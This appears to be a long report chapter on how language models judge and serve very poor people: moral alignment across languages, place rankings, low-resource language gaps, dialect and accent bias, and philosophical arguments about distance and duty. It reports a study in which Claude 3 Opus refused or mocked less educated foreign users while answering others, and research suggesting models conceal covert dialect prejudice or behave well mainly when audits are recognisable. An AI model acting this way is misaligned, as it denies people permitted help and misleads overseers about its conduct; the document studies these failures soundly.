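In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models in six languages for their own judgments of whether actions were permissible, without mentioning any population. For one set of dilemmas, native speakers of each language had also given verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the majority of those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

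Translation can't explain the gap, since each group of speakers judged the dilemmas in its own language. On dilemmas from China, judged by Chinese annotators, the models even did slightly better in English than in Chinese. Hindi speakers may have disagreed more among themselves, which would make their majority verdict harder to match, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.43.

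Farid and colleagues also examined how the strongest of these models, from the Qwen family, justified its answers. Another model classified the explanations, and a human expert checked 40 of them. The Qwen model's explanations relied mostly on consequences in five of the languages and mostly on duty in Hindi. The emphasis on duty fits some research on South Asian ethics. The reasoning otherwise followed similar steps in every language, and the values linked to the model's decisions seldom matched those of the language's speakers. Asking a question in Hindi instead of English may therefore change the verdict without reliably bringing it closer to Indian values.

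Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found a similar pattern across a wider range of countries. They asked GPT-4o mini questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about how justifiable various actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using each country's survey languages. The model's answers varied by language but were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated the differences between Western and non-Western countries.

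The model rated bribery and cheating on taxes as unacceptable almost everywhere, and its ratings were stricter than people's. Its answers on divorce, abortion and homosexuality clustered around the range typical of Western countries, so they differed more from people's answers elsewhere. It rated the death penalty, suicide and prostitution as more acceptable than people in non-Western countries did.

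Some of this follows from the study's design. The prompts did not name a country, so two countries surveyed only in Spanish received the same score, however much their people disagree. A model's answers can also differ from a population's without being wrong; condemning bribery in every language may be right. But an agency would be mistaken to treat the model's answer in Urdu as the opinion of Pakistanis.

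A developer's home country also seems to matter little. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two values surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, made little difference.

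Local differences may show more clearly when a question leaves its subject implicit. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested six leading models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Some dilemmas depended on whether public institutions work, such as whether it is acceptable to pay an official informally for a permit. Answers to these varied more between languages than answers about private matters, such as deceiving a friend, but only when the wording left the role of institutions implicit. In those cases, the models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali.

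The evidence is tentative. The planned comparison between the two wordings fell just short of statistical significance, and differences between languages tracked real differences in corruption and the rule of law only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese. But the question matters to the very poor, who often deal with offices that don't work properly. A mother who pays a clerk for her child's birth certificate may have no other way to get it, and a model that judges her payment as it would judge one in Copenhagen misjudges her situation.

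### When the format matters more than the country

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are reasonably stable. Khan and colleagues, who found that a neutral option removed the ranking of lives by country, also tested this assumption on 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the response options, or had five models reply with a number instead of the full text. Neither change affects a question's meaning.

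The researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical spread in public opinion across 15 countries was 0.114, about a third of the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" on the four-option questions. The changes of format often shifted the models' answers by more than this. A researcher could therefore find that a model agrees with Germans, reverse the options, and find that it agrees with Nigerians. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed models' moral verdicts.

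Bias from the question format most weakens claims that a model holds a particular country's values. It weakens the findings on moral stereotyping less, because a format that pushed answers upwards would probably raise the estimates for both Canada and Nigeria, whereas Zewail and colleagues found estimates that were too high for one and too low for the other. But repeating a question ten times doesn't remove a bias in its format, so the size of the errors is less certain than their direction.

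### The same person in a poorer setting

Comparisons between countries can hide what models assume about poor people within each country. Howard and colleagues studied these assumptions with sets of pictures that show the same person in surroundings suggesting a low, middle or high income. They asked six models that accept images and text to list the person's likely moral, ethical and political values. Since the person stayed the same, differences between the lists had to come from the surroundings or from chance.

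In the World Values Survey, people with lower incomes express more support for authority, such as confidence in the army and the police and approval of strong leaders. All six models reversed this pattern, attributing values such as order and deference more often to the person in richer surroundings. On a scale from −1 (the reverse of the survey's ranking) to 1 (the same ranking), the models' average scores ranged from −0.83 to −0.33. Larger versions of one model made the same error.

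Howard and colleagues also replaced the pictures with written descriptions. In the four models that gave usable answers, the average moved from −0.54 to −0.18, and one model got the order right. Models therefore seem to learn the association partly from text, and pictures strengthen it.

Several of the models ordered the income groups much as the survey does for loyalty and for sanctity, another name for purity. The error on authority may also come partly from how the models interpret the term. A man in an expensive office looks like someone who gives orders, so a model may be describing the authority he has rather than his respect for other people's. Four of the models did worse when the person looked Middle Eastern, ordering the income groups less accurately than chance, perhaps because they described such people as devout and family-minded whatever the surroundings.

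Some models also described the poor as kinder and less capable. In one Qwen model's lists of ethical values, the warmth score fell from 0.71 in the low-income setting to 0.43 in the high-income one, while the competence score rose from 0.24 to 0.31. This could affect who gets help, because a model that treats poor people as less capable might underestimate what they would do with a cash grant, and so how much it would benefit them. Howard and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

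Even a model that matched the survey perfectly would have no good reason to guess one person's politics from their kitchen. One newer model, Gemma 4 31B, refused more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Ranking places

*The Silicon Gaze* (2026), the best-known study of how models describe places, found a strong preference for rich ones. Kerche, Zook and Graham sent ChatGPT 20.3 million queries comparing countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods on questions ranging from which country is safer to where people are more beautiful. According to *When Models Map the World* (2026), the model was GPT-4o mini and had to choose between two places each time.

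ChatGPT tended to favour the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia, according to CADE's *Oxford Internet Institute study finds ChatGPT reinforces global inequalities*. ChatGPT ranked poorer regions near the bottom much more often, especially those in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and parts of Asia. Its rankings of neighbourhoods within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro followed existing social and racial divides.

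An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method in Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* (2026), saying that forced choices and older models do not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT. This is a fair point about how often users would see such rankings, since someone who asked an open question about beauty might well get a polite refusal to compare.

But the forced choice does not explain why the answers favour rich places. Mazeika and colleagues also used forced choices when they tested GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, and its answers favoured poorer countries. Their questions were about whose lives to save, whereas these are about what places are like. So a model can favour Nigerians when lives are at stake and still rank Nigeria low on almost everything else.

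That combination could hurt people in Nigeria whenever a decision depends on a place's image. If an investor asks a model for a promising city, or a charity asks where its staff will be effective, the answer may be based on reputation. Some of the rankings may be accurate, since crime differs between countries and there are statistics on it. Beauty has no such statistics, so the model can only repeat what people have written about it.

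Kerche and colleagues regard such bias as intrinsic to generative AI rather than a fault developers can correct, but an audit of one small model from 2024 cannot establish that. Hu and colleagues greatly reduced another bias by changing a model's training text.

### Simulating people nobody asked

Surveys in poor villages are slow and expensive (IDinsight's 2019 grant was for $474,374), so some researchers have suggested having models answer in place of the respondents. By default, models are bad substitutes for very poor people. Howard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models adjusted with human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans. Zewail argues in a statement from UMass Amherst (2026) that social scientists should not replace human participants with models at all.

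Telling a model to answer as a poor farmer might help, but there is little direct evidence on how well models simulate people with very low incomes. The closest large test concerns whole countries. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* covers 125 of them and attributes the models' accuracy almost entirely to one figure that the researchers supplied in the prompt, rather than to rich knowledge of each country.

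A model can therefore extend an existing survey, for instance by adapting a national figure to a related question, but it is much less useful where no survey exists. Redfern and colleagues believe their study was the first in either Ghana or Kenya to ask people directly how much they valued a lower risk of death. Before 2019, a researcher who wanted to put that figure in a prompt would have had to extrapolate it from richer countries.

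## Worse answers for the people who ask

A farmer who asks a model about a sick goat in Yoruba, or in broken English, may get worse advice than someone who asks the same question in fluent English, even if the model's value judgments give everyone equal weight. In the best models, this gap has nearly closed for widely written languages but remains large for languages with very little text. A user's education, accent or dialect can also affect the answer.

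### Yoruba scores, old and new

The current edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, available in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. The table shows Spanish and the three lowest-scoring languages. The last two columns come from an earlier edition, which used a different translation of the exam, so the comparison over time is rough.

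| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) | Haiku 4.5 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 52.7% |

The best Yoruba score rose from 80 to 98.5 per cent of the English one, and the worst from 53 to 87 per cent. These percentages make the remaining gap look small. If a model answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly in English, it gets 10 per cent wrong. It would get about 11 per cent wrong in Yoruba at 98.5 per cent of its English score, and nearly 22 per cent, more than twice the English rate, at 87 per cent. Someone who can afford only the smallest model still faces a substantial gap. All the current scores come from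 the highest effort setting, which probably uses far more computation than a quick reply to a free user.

OpenAI's models started from a lower point. On translated school science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 per cent in English and 6.1 per cent in Amharic, according to figures OpenAI published in 2024. Random guessing would have done better, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 and 42.7 per cent. Progress then slowed for a while. MultiLingual's *GPT-5* reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was only marginally better than the earlier o3 in Swahili and Yoruba.

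Models that score about the same in English can differ widely in other languages. Azime and colleagues compared models on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks that includes translation and mathematics. GPT-4.1, from 2025, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, averaged 80.6 in English but only 43.5 in the African languages. A charity that chose the free model because of its English results would give its African users much worse service.

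Yoruba is also one of the better-supported African languages. Azime and colleagues put it in the highest of their four categories of readiness for AI safety testing, along with 14 others, including Hausa and Swahili. Wolof and Fon are in the third. The lowest category contains every African language missing from FLORES-200 except Nigerian Pidgin. FLORES-200, a widely used collection of translated sentences, covers only 57 African languages.

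### Reading a passage in Fon

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on articles in 18 languages. One of the languages was Fon, or Fongbe, which has about two million speakers, mostly in Benin. The 150 articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work in hundreds of languages. The models answered questions about each article, and the questions and answers were always in English, so only the language of the article changed.

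They scored each answer by the words it shared with a reference answer:

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

An eight-word answer that shares five words with a twelve-word reference scores 10/20, or 0.5. The average score on the harder questions was 0.456 for English articles and 0.078 (about 17 per cent) lower across 16 other languages. The researchers also asked 36 of the questions without the article to see how much it helped.

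| Language of the article | Loss compared with English | Gain from having the article |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.147 |
| Swahili | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Portuguese | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| Fon | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Aymara | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.120 | 0.016 |

Part of the loss probably comes from the scoring. A model that reads an English article can copy the phrase used in the reference answer, while one that reads a Portuguese article has to translate and may choose another word. That would explain why the loss was largest on questions that ask for a specific phrase and small on questions about an article's purpose. Portuguese is therefore a fairer baseline than English, since articles in Fon and Portuguese both require translation. Scores were slightly higher for Swahili than for Portuguese, and clearly lower for Fon, Aymara and Quechua.

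The last column is more worrying, although it rests on few questions and only four of the models. The models did barely better with an article in Fon than with no article. An aid worker who recorded interviews in Fon and asked a model, in English, what the villagers need could get an answer that sounds well informed but uses almost nothing the villagers said. That would count as omission in the score for comparing groups, even though the interviews were in the input.

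Religious articles may even overstate the models' performance, since much of the translated text in small languages is religious. The same three languages also had the largest losses when da Silva and Eicher used the more varied sentences of FLORES-200. People shown two answers from the same model modestly favoured the one based on the better-resourced language, choosing it in 61.6 per cent of the 138 comparisons in which they had a preference.

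### English is not always the best language

Other research complicates the idea that models work best in English and do worse in languages with fewer resources. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 12 languages, using short scenarios that were each followed by a yes-or-no question. One scenario reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the model must say whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native speakers answered between 94 and 98 per cent of such questions correctly in every language.

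GPT-4o was right 94 per cent of the time in Spanish, 92 per cent in Catalan and 82 per cent in English. DeepSeek-V3 was right 93 per cent of the time in Italian and 75 per cent in English. Grok-3 did about equally well in English and Spanish. All three did worst in Greek and Japanese, and their Japanese scores of 51 to 59 per cent were not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Japanese speakers are not poor and have plenty of text in their language, and Catalan has far fewer speakers than English, so neither wealth nor the size of a language fully explains its score. Closeness to Spanish predicted scores better than closeness to English did. The study is good evidence against a simple ranking of major languages, though the models it tested are old. It provides little evidence about the languages with the least text online, because none of the 12 it covered is anywhere near as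 scarce there as Fon or Wolof.

### How a language falls behind

The main underlying cause is a lack of text. Wolof has 23 million speakers, but for *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) could find only 13 million tokens (words or parts of words) of raw Wolof text, perhaps as much as a hundred novels. Azime and colleagues found that, across 14 African languages, GPT-4o did better in those with more web text, with a correlation of 0.85 for identifying a text's topic and 0.64 for translation. Da Silva and Eicher also found that resources were the best predictor of the comprehension gap.

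Tokens also affect what people pay. The program that divides text into tokens keeps common words whole. Developers build it mostly from text in major languages, so it tends to cut words in small languages into more pieces. If a question needs three times as many tokens in Fon as in English, a service that charges by the token costs a Fon speaker three times as much. At that ratio, the longest document the model can read at once is also only a third as long in Fon. It is less clear whether the extra pieces make text harder for the model to understand. Da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive link, but they counted tokens with a single OpenAI program instead of each model's own.

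A model that has learned from English text how to treat dehydration may be able to use that knowledge in a Catalan conversation, because training has taught it how Catalan relates to Spanish and English. This transfer works badly when a language has few close relatives online and little translated text. The model may then fail to recognise a question that it could answer in English. It may also recognise the question but reply in the wrong language, such as English, which doesn't help someone who speaks only Bambara. GPT-4o often replied in the wrong language when Azime and colleagues wrote to it in Fon, Oromo or Bambara.

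Developers may not notice these failures, because the tests for small languages are poor as well. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested how well models from 2024 and 2025 translate English sentences. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the Hausa translations between 4.0 and 4.5 and the Fongbe ones between 1.0 and 2.2. But BERTScore, a common automatic measure, scored Claude Sonnet 4 slightly higher in Fongbe (0.884) than in Hausa (0.878). BERTScore compares numerical representations of sentences, and the program that produces them gives nearly all Fongbe sentences similar representations. Another automatic measure ranked a small Qwen model first in Fongbe, although that model's translations had the least overlap with the reference translations.

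Those reference translations were unreliable too. Adjovi and colleagues checked 50 of them and found corrupted characters and Chinese in place of Fongbe. Human judges can catch such errors, but they are hard to recruit for a language that schools seldom teach. The Fongbe speakers in the study rated their own speaking at 4.6 out of 5, but their reading at 3.0 and writing at 2.0.

That last finding suggests many Fongbe speakers would rather talk to a model than type. In *AfriVox*, Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026) tested speech models on 20 African languages and more than 100 African accents of English. They found large differences in quality even between languages the models officially support. Unscripted speech, which a real caller would use, caused further problems.

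Some of this is fairly easy to fix. Awobade and colleagues gave one speech model extra training in three Nigerian languages and cut its transcription errors by up to 54 per cent. Lecorvé and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company Orange, made up for the missing Wolof text by translating English instructions with Google Translate. Two native speakers rated the accuracy of 50 translated sentences at 4.59 out of 5. The resulting models, small enough for a company to run on its own machines, rivalled much larger commercial ones on Wolof tasks.

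A model can learn Wolof from translated text, but that text contains no new information about Wolof speakers. The model could explain a phone contract in excellent Wolof and still misjudge what a Senegalese villager needs.

### The same question from someone else

Users can get different answers even when they all write in the same language. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which newer models have long since replaced. The study put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about school science or common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country.

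On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. The drop was largest for users who were both. On the science questions, Claude and Llama also did worse for some of these users, while GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance. Nationality mattered less among the well educated. GPT-4 and Llama were about equally accurate for highly educated American, Iranian and Chinese users, but Claude was less accurate for the Iranians.

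Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3.61 per cent when it saw no biography. The other two models refused no more often than usual. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74 per cent of Claude's replies to less educated users. Claude told one user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered questions about nuclear power or female anatomy for some users but not for less educated ones from Iran or Russia.

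The researchers suggest that feedback training could be responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model may learn to avoid answering people it might mislead. Claude may also have treated the biography as a character to play, since it sometimes replied in exaggerated broken English. The biographies were partly caricatures written by a language model, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a science question.

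But a chatbot that remembers past conversations can build a similar profile without the user writing one. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. The nearest later evidence comes from Kearney and colleagues, who found that identity cues in a question changed the medical and salary advice that models gave.

### Accents

Speech reveals a person's background even when they don't describe it, but this seems to matter little on multiple-choice tests. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one Voxtral model answered between 78.75 and 80.5 per cent of questions correctly for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options changed its score by up to 5.25 points, more than accent did.

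Open-ended requests leave more room for a model's replies to differ between speakers. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much models' replies vary with the speaker's accent, using recordings of real people. On one set of recordings, the average variation was 8.25 for requests for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. A second set, with other accents, showed the same contrast. Hiring is an obvious place to look for discrimination, so developers may have trained models to be careful there, much as models split money equally when an audit is easy to recognise. Reviewing a candidate may also give a model less freedom than giving advice.

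The difference can be hard for users to notice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that speakers with Eastern European accents received the less helpful reply more often than speakers with any other accent, but that the replies were equally respectful in 88 per cent of comparisons. Someone who gets a polite but less helpful answer has no reason to complain, because they never see the answer another caller would have heard. The evidence for the bias is mixed. When a judge model picked the best and worst replies from a group, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English.

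### Dialects

A model may give an accented speaker a worse answer because it misheard the question, not because of a stereotype. Testing with written dialect rules out mishearing. *That Ain't Right* (2025) tested several models on the same questions in standard English, African American English and West African Pidgin English, and accuracy fell noticeably in one of the two dialects. Misunderstanding could still explain the drop, since models are trained on less text in these dialects.

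Other researchers have therefore asked models to judge the writer instead of answering a question. Hofmann and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 and distinguished overt racism, which appears when a prompt names a group, from covert prejudice against the way its members write. The Inclusive Design Research Centre reproduces their conclusion that feedback training does not remove the covert prejudice and can widen the gap between the two, because the model learns to hide its prejudice on the surface. This could partly explain why large models favour poorer countries when asked to compare countries explicitly, while people from those countries still fare worse in ordinary use. But the original study was about African Americans, and nobody has shown that the explanation applies to nationality or poverty.

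A Canadian experiment is more relevant to the global poor. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "trustworthy" or "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

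Comparing the two Nigerian varieties helps separate a model's response to race from its response to a dialect's low prestige, because both varieties suggest a Nigerian writer but only one is the language of schools and offices. Comparing only American varieties cannot separate these effects. The distinction matters for the very poor, who are more likely to write the way they speak.

Azime and colleagues, citing the reference work *Ethnologue*, call Nigerian Pidgin the most widely spoken language in Africa. In Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025), the computer scientist Ogbuokiri warns that bias against the language could lock people out of medical chatbots or get their online accounts shut down. Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari are leading a project to remove the bias from language models.

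The reward models used in feedback training may be one source of these worse answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues compared how such models score matching texts in mainstream and African American English, and found biases against African American English. A reward model with this bias would train a language model to give less weight to the same content when it is written in that dialect. Adding more dialect text to pretraining would not correct this, because feedback training would reintroduce the bias.

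### When a worse answer becomes a judgment

A model that gets the capital of Chad wrong in Wolof has made a factual error without judging anyone. But the same weakness in Wolof becomes part of a value judgment when it helps decide who is hired, treated or believed.

Medical triage shows how this can happen without prejudice. Suppose a clinic uses a model to rate the urgency of patients' symptoms from 0 to 10, and sees anyone rated above 6 the same day. The average rating is 4. As with the grants for herders and townspeople, unclear evidence pulls the estimate towards the average. Say the model gives the average a weight of 0.1 when patients describe their symptoms in English, and 0.6 when they use Fon.

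| True urgency | Estimate from English | Estimate from Fon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 |

The seriously ill English speaker is seen the same day, while the equally ill Fon speaker waits. The model overestimates the urgency of the Fon speaker with mild symptoms, but that patient does not benefit because 3.2 is still below the cut-off. The errors balance out on average, but they harm only the Fon speakers who badly need help. A better design would alert a nurse when the model can't understand a patient, so that the nurse could call an interpreter.

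A second risk arises when models help decide whom to hire or believe, because they may treat the quality of someone's language as evidence about the person. An employer's model might take Pidgin in a cover letter as a sign of carelessness. A model that summarises complaints for an official might find a garbled translation inconsistent and mark the complaint as doubtful. In both cases, the model understands less of what the person wrote and then counts that difficulty against them.

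Refusals are closer to value judgments. Claude 3 Opus gave other people an answer that it withheld from a villager, so it had the knowledge, and its refusal was in effect a decision about who should have the information. The refusal may have been meant to protect the user from being misled, but people with the fewest other sources still got the least information.

### Promises to close the gap

In September 2026 a coalition of companies, governments and charities set a five-year goal for languages that AI serves badly. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* states that within that time an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak such languages should be able to use AI "in their own language and voice". The partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and African groups such as the research network Masakhane. They plan to collect open language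 data with the speakers' consent, build benchmarks, turn the data into working tools and protect people's privacy.

The goal includes no standard for how good the tools must be. A model can be "used" in Fon even if it is right 60 per cent of the time, so the benchmarks matter a great deal, and the partners still have to build them. The partners also acknowledge that many people lack the basics for using AI, which better language data will not provide.

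In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, governments and developers recognised the need for stronger multilingual abilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum adds that safety training rarely happens outside English and, where it does, covers only a few major languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks include 10 to 20 languages.

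Translating existing tests would be the quickest way to cover more languages, but the Forum warns that translated tests can miss harms that have no English equivalent. Automatic grading is also risky. When Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its partners tested models in ten languages, a judge model's grades differed materially from those of human experts in several of them. For languages like Fon, the partners will therefore have to find and pay people who speak the language, read it well and know the subject, and Adjovi and colleagues' experience suggests that few such people exist.

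## Whether distance should reduce what is owed

If it is a fault for a model to give distant people less weight, then distance must not reduce what others owe them. Some philosophers think it does, but most of their arguments are about how much a comfortable person must give up for strangers. A model that advises an aid agency on dividing a fixed budget faces a different question. Even if people may keep their money instead of giving it to strangers, it does not follow that they should favor the nearer of two strangers when they do give.

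### A pond and a famine

In November 1971, at least nine million people from East Bengal were destitute refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give them far more. The argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
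3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money for relief.

It follows that they ought to give, and that giving is a duty rather than charity. Few people deny the first premise, and the third is a matter of fact, so most critics attack the second. Singer also offers a weaker version of it, which applies only when people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant. Even this version requires people to go without new clothes wanted only for show. The full version requires them to keep giving until another pound would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved.

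Neither version of Singer's principle mentions distance. Singer holds that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a stranger in Bengal ten thousand miles away. He argues that nobody who accepts impartiality can discriminate against a person merely for being far away. That seems right, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that impartiality is all there is to morality.

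Singer allows one reason to help people nearby first, which is that donors may know better how to help them. He thought this reason no longer held by 1971, because relief organisations had expert observers who could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as to someone on the donor's own block. The reason may apply again to a donor who relies on a language model, since models have less information about the very poor. By Singer's reasoning, that donor should consult the expert observers.

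Singer also compared Britain's gift of £14.75 million to the refugees with the £440 million it expected to spend on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Singer inferred that the government valued the aircraft about thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives. Researchers calculate exchange rates from models' choices in a similar way, and a similar objection applies. A government may spend more at home because it considers itself responsible for its own citizens, without thinking that foreigners' lives matter less.

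Many people accept a duty to save the drowning child but feel no guilt when they throw away a charity's letter. *Living High and Letting Die* (Unger, 1996) examines this difference with two cases. In one, the owner of a restored vintage Mercedes meets a man whose leg is bleeding badly because he cut it on barbed wire while trespassing. Driving him to hospital would do over $5,000 of damage to the leather seats, so the owner drives off and the man loses his leg. In the other, someone receives a letter from UNICEF, correctly believes that $100 would save more than thirty children from dying soon, and throws the letter away.

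Most people judge the driver harshly and the recipient of the letter leniently, although nearly every difference that seems relevant supports the opposite judgment. Helping the man would have cost over fifty times as much. He risked losing a leg, while more than thirty children risked death, and he was largely to blame for his injury. Unger's explanation is that the man's need is conspicuous and the children's is not. Being conspicuous is different from being near, since a shabby person lying in one of New York's gloomiest streets may be in plain view without holding anyone's attention.

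Unger acknowledges that logic alone does not settle which judgment to revise, so one could conclude that the driver did nothing wrong either. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, raises a deeper objection, that Unger's last chapter undermines the earlier ones. In that chapter, Unger argues that the meaning of moral words depends on context, and accepts that in ordinary conversation people can correctly say they have no obligations to distant children.

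Feldman's criticism does not affect the point about attention. In language models, the counterpart to attention is how often something appears in the training text, which covers some disasters at length and hardly mentions others. If being conspicuous does not strengthen a person's claim on a driver, it is hard to see why being mentioned often should strengthen a person's claim in a model's judgment.

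### The same machine, near and far

Unger's two cases differ in many ways besides distance, but a test of distance itself has to keep everything else the same. The philosopher Frances Kamm disputes that distance in itself is irrelevant, though Singer (2004) wrote in *Outsiders* that he knew of nobody who had. Kamm (2012), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, describes the standard question as whether, all else being equal, people have a stronger duty to aid a stranger just because that stranger is near.

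In one of Kamm's pairs of cases, a visitor to a foreign country can save a child drowning in a pond by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop the child out. The pond is beside the visitor in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. In both cases, the machine is certain to work, nobody else can help, and the visitor has no tie to the child. Kamm judges that the visitor has a stronger duty to the child nearby.

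Nearness alone cannot be a reason to help, since a nearby stranger who is well needs no help. It could at most strengthen the reason that someone's need provides. *Charity Obligations*, a University of Southampton teaching page, summarises Kamm's account of why it would. On this account, what is close looms larger from a person's perspective than what is far away. Morality allows people to act from this perspective, and those who do so acquire strong duties to aid people near them.

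The argument is more persuasive as a point about consistency. Most people think they may spend $500 on a holiday even though the money could save a distant child. They are giving extra weight to what is close to them, starting with their own lives. Someone who relies on that extra weight to justify a holiday can hardly deny it to a child drowning nearby.

Survey evidence gives the intuition little support. When Nagel and Waldmann removed the differences that usually accompany distance, distance itself had no effect on how obliged people felt. Kamm's defenders could answer that careful judgments about well-constructed cases count for more than an average of quick ones. But the argument also has a limited scope. It explains why people who put their own lives first take on duties to those nearby, and an aid agency has no personal life to put first. If the agency has $500 and can save either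 child, the argument gives it no reason to prefer the child closer to its head office.

Kamm also thinks that distances other than the one between helper and victim could matter. A person's means of helping may be near the victim even when the person is not. On that view, an agency with its headquarters in Geneva and a warehouse in Burkina Faso is near people in Burkina Faso.

The philosopher Hartford points out that if nearness strengthens duties, the countries nearest to refugees owe them the most, even if other countries are better able to help. Refugees would also have to make dangerous journeys to strengthen their claims, as many already do. A defender could reply that nearness is only one source of duties and that richer countries may owe the neighbouring ones a share of the cost. But that duty to share the cost would be one that distance does not weaken.

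### Limits on what one person must give

In *Beneficence, duty and distance*, Miller (2004) accepts a firm duty to rescue people nearby but not Singer's conclusion about famine relief. Miller's Principle of Sympathy requires people to care about others' needs only up to the point where caring any more would put them at significant risk of a worse life. A separate Principle of Nearby Rescue requires them to help someone they encounter nearby who is in imminent peril. Miller holds that this duty comes from a special responsiveness to urgent danger close by, so accepting it does not commit anyone to a demanding duty towards everybody in need.

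Miller's approach avoids a problem that repeated requests raise for Singer's principle. Someone who gives $100 in answer to a charity's letter may receive another letter the next day. Singer's principle applies again to each letter, and although no single gift is a significant sacrifice, 200 of them cost $20,000. Slater (2021), in *Miller's Tale*, considers it an advantage that Miller's principle concerns people's dispositions instead of every possible occasion for giving. Slater still finds the principle inadequate, partly because a person whose happiness depends on expensive pursuits seems to owe less than someone content with cheap ones.

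In the case of the machine, the child beside the visitor falls under Nearby Rescue and the distant child only under Sympathy. On Miller's view, then, distance matters only when somebody encounters a person in urgent danger. A family that has been poor for years has no special claim to help from the people next door just because they live nearby. Miller also suggests that relationships between affluent people in developed countries and needy people in developing ones may create obligations that go beyond sympathy. A developer that pays people in poor countries to rate a model's answers could have such a relationship with them.

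*Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue from an imperfect duty to help the needy. Both are moral requirements, but only the imperfect duty leaves people some freedom to choose whom they help, when and how. *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid* (Igneski, 2001), a reply to Kamm, uses determinacy to explain the difference between the pond and the famine. At the pond, one child needs a particular action from one passer-by. In a famine, there are millions of victims and many ways to help them, so no particular gift to a particular person is a duty.

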